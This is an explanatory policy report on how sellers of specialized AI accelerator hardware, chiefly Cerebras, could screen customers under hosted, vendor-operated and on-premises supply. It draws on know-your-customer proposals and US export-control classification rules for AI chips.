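# Customer screening by sellers of specialized AI accelerator systems

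## The machines, the sellers and the ways they sell

Customer screening by hardware sellers means checking, before a machine ships, who is buying it, who will use it and for what purpose. American sellers of AI computing equipment already do this for many foreign sales because export-control law requires it. But most proposals to check who uses large amounts of AI computing power focus on the cloud, where customers rent time on machines in somebody else's data center. The US Commerce Department proposed one such rule in January 2024. According to Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report by an AI chip maker, the rule would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Some providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A company that buys the same machine and installs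 it in its own building is not a cloud customer, so this kind of rule does not cover its purchase.

Several makers of specialized AI accelerators rent out their machines over a network and also sell them outright. This makes them good cases for studying how much customer screening a seller could take on.

### What the machines do

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor. That arithmetic is mostly multiplication and addition, repeated over the billions of numbers (the parameters) that make up a model. The most common accelerator is the graphics processor, or GPU, which Nvidia and others first designed to draw images but which also suits this work. A specialized accelerator is any AI accelerator other than a GPU.

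Training creates a model by running huge amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's parameters a little at each step. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. Demand has been moving toward inference, partly because newer models work through a problem at length before they answer. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* for its 2026 share offering cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that inference will grow more than twice as fast as training infrastructure through 2029.

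Inference depends unusually heavily on memory speed. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, a widely used GPU package, reads its memory at about 8 terabytes a second, according to a comparison by Cerebras. It can therefore read the whole model about 57 times a second, which limits a single user to about 57 tokens a second without further tricks, however fast the chip multiplies. GPU operators cope with this limit by serving many users each time the chip reads the parameters.

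Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, addresses the problem by making one chip out of a whole silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimeters across that chipmakers normally cut into many separate chips. A computer built around such a chip is called a wafer-scale system. The third-generation wafer has 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which it reads at 21 petabytes a second, 2,625 times the rate of the B200 package. The example's 140-gigabyte model needs four wafers to hold it, so large models need clusters of systems. The newest system, the CS-4, puts three wafers in one rack, according to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, with first shipments due in the last quarter of 2026.

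An inference-first accelerator is designed primarily to run finished models, but a buyer may use it for something else. Although Cerebras mainly advertises inference speed, it also sells its systems for training and says customers use them to train large frontier models. Cerebras, at least, can therefore infer little about a buyer's purpose from the product they choose.

A single machine may also combine parts from more than one vendor. Amazon (2026) announced a system that splits inference between two kinds of chip. Amazon's Trainium chips handle "prefill" (reading the user's prompt), which takes a lot of arithmetic, and Cerebras systems handle "decode" (writing the answer token by token), which strains memory. Cerebras (2026) reported a similar arrangement with the chipmaker AMD.

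### Three forms of supply

With hosted access, the customer uses the machine over a network while the vendor or a cloud company owns and runs it. Cerebras sells this by the token or as dedicated capacity, which the customer pays for even when it sits idle. Customers can also reach the service through intermediaries' storefronts, including AWS Marketplace, Microsoft Marketplace and Hugging Face.

An on-premises sale puts the machine in a facility that the buyer controls. According to Cerebras, control of the goods usually passes to the customer on shipment or delivery. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia deploys cutting-edge Cerebras CS-3 testbed for AI workloads* describes one such installation, a cluster of four systems at a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. Another is at EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center. Data Center Dynamics' *University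 of Edinburgh deploys Cerebras CS-3 cluster at EPCC supercomputing center* reports that EPCC became Cerebras's first customer outside the United States in 2021 and has since installed the newer CS-3.

EPCC runs national supercomputing services, so the people who use its computers are often not the people who bought them. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago works in a similar way. ALCF's *System Overview*, the guide to the laboratory's older Cerebras machine, describes a setup in which users submit jobs and the system handles the rest. In such cases, a seller that knows the buyer has only partial knowledge of the users.

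In a vendor-operated installation, the buyer owns or houses the machine and the vendor runs or maintains it. Cerebras manages large clusters in some customers' data centers under service agreements that it sells with the hardware. This arrangement matters for screening because the vendor's staff still work on the machine after it has left the vendor's building.

Contracts can fall between these forms. In June 2026 Cerebras signed an agreement to lease systems to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for use in AWS data centers. AWS customers who rent the systems get hosted access, but for Cerebras the arrangement looks more like a sale, because AWS houses the systems and deals with the users.

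The contract with OpenAI is harder still to classify. In December 2025, OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity (data center capacity is measured by power draw), with an option on another 1,250. The first part runs in Cerebras's own cloud. OpenAI can choose among deployment options for the rest, and Cerebras warns investors that its split between hardware and cloud revenue will depend on that choice. A seller could therefore screen a deal as a rental and later deliver hardware under it.

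Cerebras is one of several vendors in this market. At the end of 2025 the others looked roughly like this:

- **Groq** offered both a hosted service and racks for the customer's premises. In December 2025 it licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, so a buyer who wants a machine of that design may now face Nvidia as the seller.
- **SambaNova** also had both a cloud service and racks for sale.
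- **d-Matrix** sold inference cards that go into other companies' servers.
- **Tenstorrent** sold cards, workstations and servers, and licensed its processor designs to other chipmakers.
- **Etched** had announced a chip that runs only transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

All five were private companies at that point and did not publish quarterly accounts showing how much they rent out and how much they sell. The designer of a chip does not always sell to the final buyer. When d-Matrix supplies a card to a server maker, or Tenstorrent licenses a design, any check on the final customer is left to someone else unless the contract provides otherwise.

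### Who buys from Cerebras, and in what form

Cerebras listed its shares on Nasdaq in May 2026 and now publishes quarterly results. Its 2025 revenue was $510.0 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*, about 86% of that came from two customers in the United Arab Emirates, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the technology group G42. MBZUAI accounted for 62% and G42 for 24%. Accounting rules class the two as related parties, so most of Cerebras's revenue came from connected buyers. In the first quarter of 2026, MBZUAI accounted for 63% of revenue and G42 for 11%.

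A seller with so few large customers can investigate each of them thoroughly, since one investigation covers a great deal of hardware. But it can hardly afford to lose one of them by refusing a sale, which gives it a reason not to look too hard. This is one argument for having somebody other than the seller make the final decision on the biggest sales.

The regional revenue figures in Cerebras's accounts do not show where its machines are located, because the company assigns revenue by the customer's billing address. In the first quarter of 2025, G42 and MBZUAI together accounted for 88% of revenue, or roughly $88 million, but Cerebras recorded only about $25 million for all customers outside the United States. It must therefore have billed more than $60 million of the two Emirati customers' purchases to American addresses. A customer's nationality is also not enough to establish whether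 a sale crosses a border.

The split between hardware and services has changed quickly. The annual figures below come from Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)*, those for the first two quarters of 2026 from Cerebras's own reports, and those for the third quarter from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

| Period | Hardware ($ million) | Cloud and other services ($ million) | Services as share of total |
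|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 212.0 | 78.3 | 27% |
| 2025 | 358.4 | 151.6 | 30% |
| First quarter 2026 | 110.6 | 82.8 | 43% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 54.1 | 126.0 | 70% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 68.9 | 141.9 | 67% |

Hosted access is overtaking hardware sales on these numbers. Third-quarter services revenue was 265% higher than a year earlier, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Much of that fall comes from the accounting treatment of warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Cerebras has given warrants to some of its big customers, and accounting rules treat their value as a discount on what the customer pays. Without that deduction, hardware revenue was $82.1 million in the second quarter, up from $70.3 million a year before, and $86 million in the third, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese financial news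 item. Over the first nine months of 2026, adjusted hardware revenue was about $280 million, some 18% more than the $237 million in the same months of 2025, while services revenue more than tripled.

Part of Cerebras's services revenue comes from machines it has already sold. This revenue includes software support, work on customers' models, running clusters in customers' own data centers, and some data center costs that Cerebras passes on.

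Another reason not to read the table as a count of machines is that Cerebras books the price of a sold system once, around the time of delivery, whereas a rented system brings in revenue for as long as the contract runs. If a vendor sells one machine and adds another to its rental fleet every quarter, its hardware revenue stays flat while its cloud revenue climbs steadily. The systems sold in 2024 and 2025 no longer appear in the current figures, but most of them are presumably still running.

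The growth of hosted access at Cerebras helps customer screening somewhat, because a rising share of its new business stays where the vendor or a cloud company can see who the customer is. In June, S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected the company's cloud revenue to more than triple over the year. But the number of machines in other people's buildings is also growing, and Cerebras wants to sell more of them. In *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, Wheatley (2026) quotes its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, telling analysts in November that long waits for GPUs create an opening "particularly on the hardware side".

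### A minimum of export-control vocabulary

Checks on hardware buyers are most developed in export control. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on sending commercial goods, software and technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers them.

In the simple case, an export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of the same item from one foreign country to another, and the American rules can still apply to it. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. If Cerebras ships a system from California to a university in Edinburgh, that is an export. If the university later passes the system to an institute in France, that is a reexport. If it instead passes the system to a company in Glasgow, that is an in-country transfer. The sale to Sandia was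 none of these, since the machine never left the United States.

A licence is permission from BIS for one or more particular transactions. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item (including its computing performance), the destination, the parties and the end use, and exceptions in the EAR let some shipments go ahead without one. A licence can carry conditions. For example, Cerebras's licences to export its systems to G42 and MBZUAI require both seller and customer to take security measures against diversion, which is the delivery or transfer of a machine to a user or place that BIS did not authorize.

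The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while the United Arab Emirates is in D:4. In October 2023 BIS updated its licence requirements for certain advanced chips and related items, which now cover exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The requirement also applies when the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in a D:5 country. A seller therefore needs a licence to ship a controlled system to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, even though Singapore is not in D:5, and will miss this requirement if it checks only the delivery address.

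## What a seller can see and stop under rental and under sale

The idea of checking who rents computing power came from banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require American banks to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, and also to more evasion by customers.

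In January 2021 a White House executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American companies that rent out servers, because foreign hackers were using those servers. Egan and Heim applied the idea of such checks to AI in October 2023.

### The 2023 proposal, step by step

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted the US government to know who was developing the most capable models. Under their scheme, customers have to go through the checks if their computation reaches a set threshold. A cloud provider already records how many hours each customer uses each type of chip, because it bills by the hour. It can multiply those hours by the chip's speed to get the total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at about the amount of computation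 used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time, and having the government revise it regularly.

The provider would track each customer's running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few surprises, since anyone who needs thousands of chips has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first.

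The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. It would identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, and record their nationality, home address and identity number. It would check all this against government registries, ask what the computing power is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

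After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as when a customer that said it would run a finished model seems to be training a new one. It would report to the government any customer that matches a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include a place on the Entity List (BIS's list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements), unclear funding, IP addresses in a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need. The provider would also record each decision to grant or deny access above the threshold.

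Most of this paperwork would also work for a hardware sale. A seller can ask about owners, funding, purpose and subletting, and notice an unusually large order, as easily as a cloud provider can. But a seller can't watch the customer afterwards, so it doesn't see the internet addresses, the data traffic, the changes in use or the running total.

A threshold for sales would also have to be set in operations per second rather than total operations. A rental contract has an end date, so the provider can calculate the most operations the customer could perform. A sold machine's total keeps growing for as long as it runs, but the seller knows its operations per second at signing.

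Egan and Heim suggested that the scheme could later cover companies that supply hardware and companies that use their own machines in-house, though they thought this would probably require new authority from the president.

The scheme fits inference-first machines less well. Egan and Heim focused on the computation used to develop models and left the computation used to run them for later work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further but left out services that sell access to a ready-made model, so Cerebras's sales by the token would presumably fall outside the scheme. Its dedicated capacity might be covered if the customer can choose what to run.

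### Why rental suits control

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS in December 2023, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that rental is a better place to apply controls than the sale of chips. They compared the two on four points. A chip seller can control the first country a chip goes to but has no direct control over where it goes next, and it can check the user only up to the point of sale. They list "None at this stage" for the seller's control over what the chip does and for its ability to halt the chip's use later. A cloud provider has some control on all four points, because it meters what each customer uses and can shut off access at any time.

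Heim and Egan also argued that a few advanced chips in China would add little to what Chinese developers already have, but that a buyer can pool many small purchases into a large cluster. A renter keeps no chips once the contract ends. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They preferred to refuse large amounts of computing power to organizations on the Entity List, monitor everyone else, and tighten the rules if a danger appeared.

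Very large training runs are hard for a provider to miss. An executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Heim and Egan, reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed, and would cost at least $350 million at the prices of the time. They counted fewer than a dozen organizations that trained on this scale. They expected training runs to keep doubling in size every six to twelve months, which would make them 8 to 64 times larger after three years. A threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover many more customers, which is why they wanted the government to keep adjusting it.

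A provider can also make a good guess at whether a customer is doing training or inference. During training, thousands of chips exchange data with one another at a high and regular rate, with little traffic to the outside. Inference constantly sends answers to many addresses, and its traffic usually drops at night. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy. They warn, however, that real data centers are messier than the test conditions and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

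Those signs come mostly from GPU clusters. On a wafer-scale system, much of the traffic that would run between GPUs stays inside one chip, so a vendor would probably have to learn the patterns from scratch. The vendor has an advantage here because it has only a few machine designs to study and knows them better than anyone.

Cloud providers can't see everything either. Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of the identity information they supply but can hardly alter the record of which hardware they used and for how long. Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code or data, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to make inspection impossible. They can close an account, but they can't block a particular model without inspecting the customer's work. Closing an account also doesn't retrieve models the customer has already trained and downloaded.

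### The cloud rule that remained a proposal

The Commerce Department followed the two executive orders with a proposed rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, every American provider of rented infrastructure and its foreign resellers would need a written program for identifying foreign customers. This is much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, which exempts small customers. Egan and Heim had suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and thorough checks above the threshold.

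The trade group i2Coalition (2024) argued that the proposal ignored what customer information providers can actually obtain and gave too little guidance on what an adequate program would look like. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). The complaint about access to information also applies to specialized accelerators. When a customer reaches Cerebras through another company's marketplace, that company may know more about the customer than Cerebras does.

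The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, the last event in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and Cerebras still described it as a proposal in 2026. Commerce has since addressed cloud access by restricting the supply of chips. Under a rule in force since November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

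### The three forms of supply compared

Heim and Egan compared chips with cloud access. The table also includes the vendor-operated installation, which lies between the two, and assumes an ordinary contract in each case.

| | Hosted access | Vendor-operated installation | On-premises sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the payer | Known; the provider can check again at any time | Known; the vendor can check again while the service contract runs | Known at the time of sale |
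| Identity of the actual users | Account holders, but often not the people they serve | Partly visible to the vendor's staff | Whatever the buyer declares |
| Amount of computation | Metered for billing | Measurable, if the contract lets the vendor keep the records | Only the maximum the machine could perform |
| Kind of workload | A good guess from traffic and power use | The same guess, if the owner allows it | The buyer's stated purpose |
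| Power to stop | Close the account | Withdraw staff, remote management and updates | Refuse to ship; afterwards, refuse support and new orders |
| How long the power lasts | As long as the provider runs the machine | Until the service contract ends or the owner takes over | Nearly all of it ends at delivery |

A vendor that runs a cluster in the customer's building has to know whether the machines are working, how heavily the customer uses them and who has administrator access. "None at this stage" is therefore too strong for large systems sold with years of service. The contract determines whether the vendor may use what it learns for screening. The customer also controls the building and can, in principle, send the vendor's staff away.

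Hosted access gives a seller less control in practice than the table suggests, because cutting off a big customer can be extremely expensive. OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion in January 2026 to build the infrastructure for their contract. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious uncorrected breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding loan immediately. Cerebras could technically switch off OpenAI's access, but it would need a very good reason, preferably a breach under the contract.

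The same loan shows how a rental can turn into a transfer of hardware. Cerebras may repay it in cash, services, computing capacity or hardware, or through certain transfers of assets, so a customer could receive machines as repayment of a debt. A vendor that runs its hardware checks only when it receives a purchase order would miss such a transfer.

### One customer under three contracts

Suppose a company wants a cluster for a year that can perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 8,000 H100s. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform slightly more than 10²⁶ operations over the year. The company says its own scientists will use the cluster to run a drug-design model, but in month nine it passes all of the capacity on to another firm.

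At signing, the three kinds of seller hold similar files on the customer. Each file contains the company's registration, its owners and directors, the results of checks against government lists, the stated purpose and the size of the order. The cloud provider also has payment details and the names of the first account holders. The seller of an on-premises system has the delivery address and a survey of the site. If the machine is going abroad, that seller also has export paperwork, which a sale inside the United States would not normally produce. The vendor of a vendor-operated installation has the site records and a service agreement that sets out who may do what on the machine.

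By month six, the cloud provider's file on the customer differs from a hardware seller's because it includes 182 days of billing records. If the provider uses chip-hours to calculate the most computation the cluster could have done, the customer passed 50% of the 10²⁶ threshold on day 73, 80% on day 116 and the full threshold on day 145. If the provider instead measures the chips' utilization and finds it was 40%, the customer has reached only about half the threshold. A rule would have to specify which count to use. The provider can also see whether the traffic looks like scientists querying a model during working hours or like a long training run.

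A vendor that runs the cluster on the customer's site could hold much the same usage records, plus notes from maintenance visits. If the contract leaves the usage records with the owner, the vendor may have only the maintenance notes.

The seller of the on-premises system learns little more after signing, except from requests for help. These requests are common enough to matter. Cerebras used $3.0 million of its warranty reserve in the first quarter of 2026 and $12.8 million in the same quarter of 2025. A repair request can show the seller where a machine is and who maintains it, but little about what it computes. A buyer with something to hide can also tolerate a fault or look for help elsewhere.

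The three cases also differ in the resale in month nine. A cloud customer has no machine to sell, so it can only sublet its capacity or give another firm its passwords. The provider may notice new internet addresses, a new payer or a different pattern of work. It can then require that firm to complete the identity checks and close the account if the firm refuses.

If the vendor operates the cluster, a new owner must deal with the vendor to keep the service, and the vendor can repeat the checks before agreeing. If the new owner runs the cluster itself, the vendor may learn only that the service contract has ended.

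If a buyer resells an on-premises system, the seller's records still list the original buyer. The sales contract can require the buyer to report any resale, but the seller relies on the buyer to do so unless the machine can report its own location or use.

### What a single check is worth

One advantage sellers have at the moment of sale is the small number of orders. KYC is expensive for banks because they have so many customers. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. A vendor with few buyers can afford the kind of investigation that Heim and colleagues recommend for the largest cloud customers, such as commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a company.

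A large system needs power, cooling and network connections, so the seller usually also has to learn about the building before shipping anything. A front company can produce a certificate of incorporation quite easily, but a suitable data center is much harder to fake. The seller may also learn something about the buyer's plans, for instance if the site has ten times the power the order needs. During installation, the seller's engineers can confirm that the machine went where the buyer said it would. A cloud provider, by contrast, may never meet its customer or see its offices.

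However, the seller makes its main check before anyone has used the machine. Egan and Heim acknowledge that even a cloud provider finds it difficult to verify a customer's stated purpose. The provider can at least compare the statement with usage records, but a seller has none when it makes its check. The buyer may also be honest at signing and change its plans, owners or customers a year later.

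A buyer can also split a large order among several vendors so that none of them sees its full size. Bank customers do this with cash deposits, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim propose letting cloud providers compare customer lists using cryptographic methods that reveal only the names they have in common, but they warn that American antitrust law may restrict this sharing between competitors. Hardware sellers would face the same legal risk. They would also have to compare orders over several years, because machines bought in 2024 can join a cluster with machines bought in 2026.

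Companies may already investigate a customer before a deal this large, but Heim and Egan argue that they often do only what the law strictly requires, since directors have a duty to make money for shareholders. A seller's ordinary investigation mainly checks whether the buyer can pay, so a buyer acting for a foreign military might pass it easily.

How serious these weaknesses are depends on what the check is for. The best time to screen out a buyer who is already on a government list, or who can't explain where its money comes from, is just before shipment, because a refusal then leaves the buyer without the machines. A check at the sale does little to show whether a respectable buyer later trains a dangerous model, beyond providing a name and address to start from.

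Repeat orders give a seller leverage to check on machines it has already sold. A seller whose biggest customers reorder, as Cerebras's two Emirati customers have, can ask how the earlier machines are being used, and ask to see them, before it ships more. The buyer has this reason to cooperate only while it wants another delivery.

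## Deciding whether a system is controlled

Before a seller investigates a foreign buyer, it has to work out whether the export rules list the machine. In this step, which exporters call classification, the seller matches its product to an entry on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that describes controlled goods. Sellers normally classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

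For AI accelerators, the main entries are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain those chips. The same calculation applies to GPUs and wafer-scale engines. An engineer can settle most cases with simple arithmetic if the data sheet gives the right kind of number, but Cerebras's data sheet doesn't.

### How the rules measure a chip

The first measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

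TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. According to a copy of the definition published by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the seller must use whichever gives the highest TPP.

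The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only logic chips with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors count toward the area, which in practice means chips made with processes of about 16 nanometers and below. This measure is meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* rewrote entry 3A090 around these two measures. Its first two paragraphs cover processors:

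- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers a lower tier: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A third paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside most GPUs, when sold separately. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. BIS changed many related rules in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's list of the changes doesn't include any to these thresholds.

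A computer falls under 4A090 if at least one chip in it meets the limits in 3A090. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that 4A090.a covers products containing 3A090.a chips, and that similar "z" paragraphs cover such products when they fall under other entries, such as the one for encryption equipment. A system that combines Amazon's chips with Cerebras's is therefore controlled if either kind of chip meets the 3A090 limits.

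A seller classifies a computer without adding up the total processing performance (TPP) of its chips, but must add it up when applying for a licence. The August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile requires applicants to give the combined TPP of all the chips in each item they export. For a rack with three wafers, that is three times the TPP of one wafer.

### The figures for five chips

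Nvidia lists the faster version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimeters gives a density of 19.4. The table shows the same calculations for four other chips, based on their makers' figures. Cerebras's current wafer, the WSE-3, appears twice because it is unclear which speed is right.

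| Chip | Speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither a nor b |
| Groq, first generation | 750 at 8 bits | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | 3A090.a |
| SambaNova SN40L | 638 at 16 bits | 10,208 | Not published | – | 3A090.a |
| Cerebras WSE-3, as advertised | 125,000 at 16 bits | 2,000,000 | 46,225 | 43.3 | 3A090.a |
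| Cerebras WSE-3, at a tenth of that | 12,500 at 16 bits | 200,000 | 46,225 | 4.3 | 3A090.a |

All three specialized accelerators have a TPP above 4,800, so their density doesn't matter. Groq's chip is the closest to that threshold, at 25% above it. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its TPP is just below the 2,400 that would have put it in paragraph b.

### Does Cerebras's figure include skipped zeros?

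TPP must be calculated from a chip's speed on dense data, meaning data processed in full. Makers often advertise a higher figure for sparse data, meaning data with many zeros. Many of the numbers in an AI model are zero, or a developer can set them to zero without much harm, and a chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero because they add nothing to the result. The higher figure counts the skipped steps as if the chip had done them. heise online's *For super AI supercomputers* reports that Nvidia claims twice the normal speed for the H100 on sparse data.

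Cerebras (2024) announced the WSE-3 with "125 petaflops of peak AI performance", or 125,000 trillion operations a second. Several sources agree that this is a sparse figure. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls it sparse and says Cerebras has disclosed no dense equivalent. XPU.pub (2024) gives the sparsity multiple as ten. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reports that a cluster of 2,048 systems is rated at 256 exaflops "with sparse data", or 125 petaflops per system.

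The previous wafer, the WSE-2, provides a check on the tenfold multiple. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives its speed as 7,500 trillion operations a second. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) says it has 850,000 cores running at 1.1 billion cycles a second. Together, these figures imply almost exactly eight operations per core per cycle, or four multiply-accumulate steps, as one would expect of a small core doing every calculation in full. Cerebras announced the WSE-3 as twice as fast as the WSE-2, which would put the WSE-3's dense speed at about 15,000 trillion operations a second. If the advertised 125,000 trillion were dense, the WSE-2 would have run at 62,500 trillion, more than eight times Gwennap's figure.

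The 125 petaflops therefore almost certainly include operations skipped because they involve zeros. The dense speed is probably between 12,500 and 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP between 200,000 and 240,000. Even the lower TPP is about 42 times the 4,800 threshold, so the classification stays the same.

The difference between sparse and dense speed matters more when someone adds up many machines. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* equates one wafer with about 62 H100s by comparing their sparse speeds. On dense speed, the number is closer to 13, because skipping zeros only doubles Nvidia's figure. A data center reaches the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule with six wafers at the advertised speed, but needs 60 if their dense speed is a tenth of that. The published definition also requires sellers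 to assume the highest rate in the manufacturer's brochure, so someone who misses the sentence about dense data could easily use the wrong number. Cerebras could end the uncertainty by publishing the dense figure.

### What the two measures catch badly

TPP leaves out memory speed, which usually limits how fast a language model can answer a single user. Density makes the problem slightly worse, because a chip with a lot of on-chip memory has less room for arithmetic circuits and so gets a lower density.

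A 300-square-millimeter chip based on the WSE-3's design would have a TPP of about 1,300 at the lower dense estimate and about 1,560 at the higher one. Both are below 1,600, so the chip would fall outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b. It would still read its on-chip memory at about 136 terabytes a second, 17 times the rate at which Nvidia's B200 reads its own memory. But each chip would hold less than 0.3 gigabytes, so a 140-gigabyte model would need about 490 of them. Sending data between so many chips would lose much of the speed that Cerebras gains by leaving the wafer whole.

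The entries also apply to each chip separately. A system with 1,000 chips, each with a TPP of 1,500, would have a combined TPP of 1.5 million, as much as about 95 H100s, but would still fall outside 4A090. Another rule partly covers this case. IFP, an American think tank, explains that sellers need a licence to send even many less powerful chips to China if the buyer will use them in a "supercomputer", which the EAR define by the performance of the whole machine. But the rule applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to believe, that the buyer is building one.

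Some designers build a single model into the chip's circuits. Such a chip can be extremely fast, but it can't train anything or run a different model. It's not obvious what its TPP should be, since multiplying by a fixed number takes much simpler circuits than multiplying any two numbers. TPP also wouldn't reflect the most important fact about the chip, which is the model it contains. Exporting such a chip also exports a model, and the November 2026 rule removed the separate control entry for model parameters, according to Morrison Foerster.

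Analog chips are also hard to classify. They represent numbers as voltages or currents and multiply them using the physical properties of the circuit. Entry 3A090 applies to chips with digital processing units, and the TPP formula needs a bit length, which an analog value doesn't have. A seller could plausibly argue that the analog part has no TPP. This gap is small for now because few companies run large language models on analog chips.

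### The memory limit in the January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule about exports to China and Macau, added a measure of memory speed. BIS had normally refused applications to send 3A090.a chips there, under a policy called a presumption of denial. Since January 15, 2026, it has considered some applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and HBM is a fast form of it. The exporter must also meet other conditions, including checks on the Chinese customer.

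The limits seem to follow the products that BIS gives as examples. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily because it has the same TPP as the H100 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The B200's memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second is alone enough to disqualify it.

The memory limit counts only DRAM bandwidth, which is a weakness when it is applied to specialized accelerators. Groq's first chip has no DRAM. It keeps the model in on-chip memory called SRAM, which it reads at up to 80,000 gigabytes a second, ten times as fast as the B200 reads the model. Its DRAM bandwidth is therefore zero, and with a TPP of 6,000 it is within both limits. SambaNova's SN40L combines on-chip memory with HBM and slower DRAM, but its HBM speed is roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second, so it is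 also within the limits.

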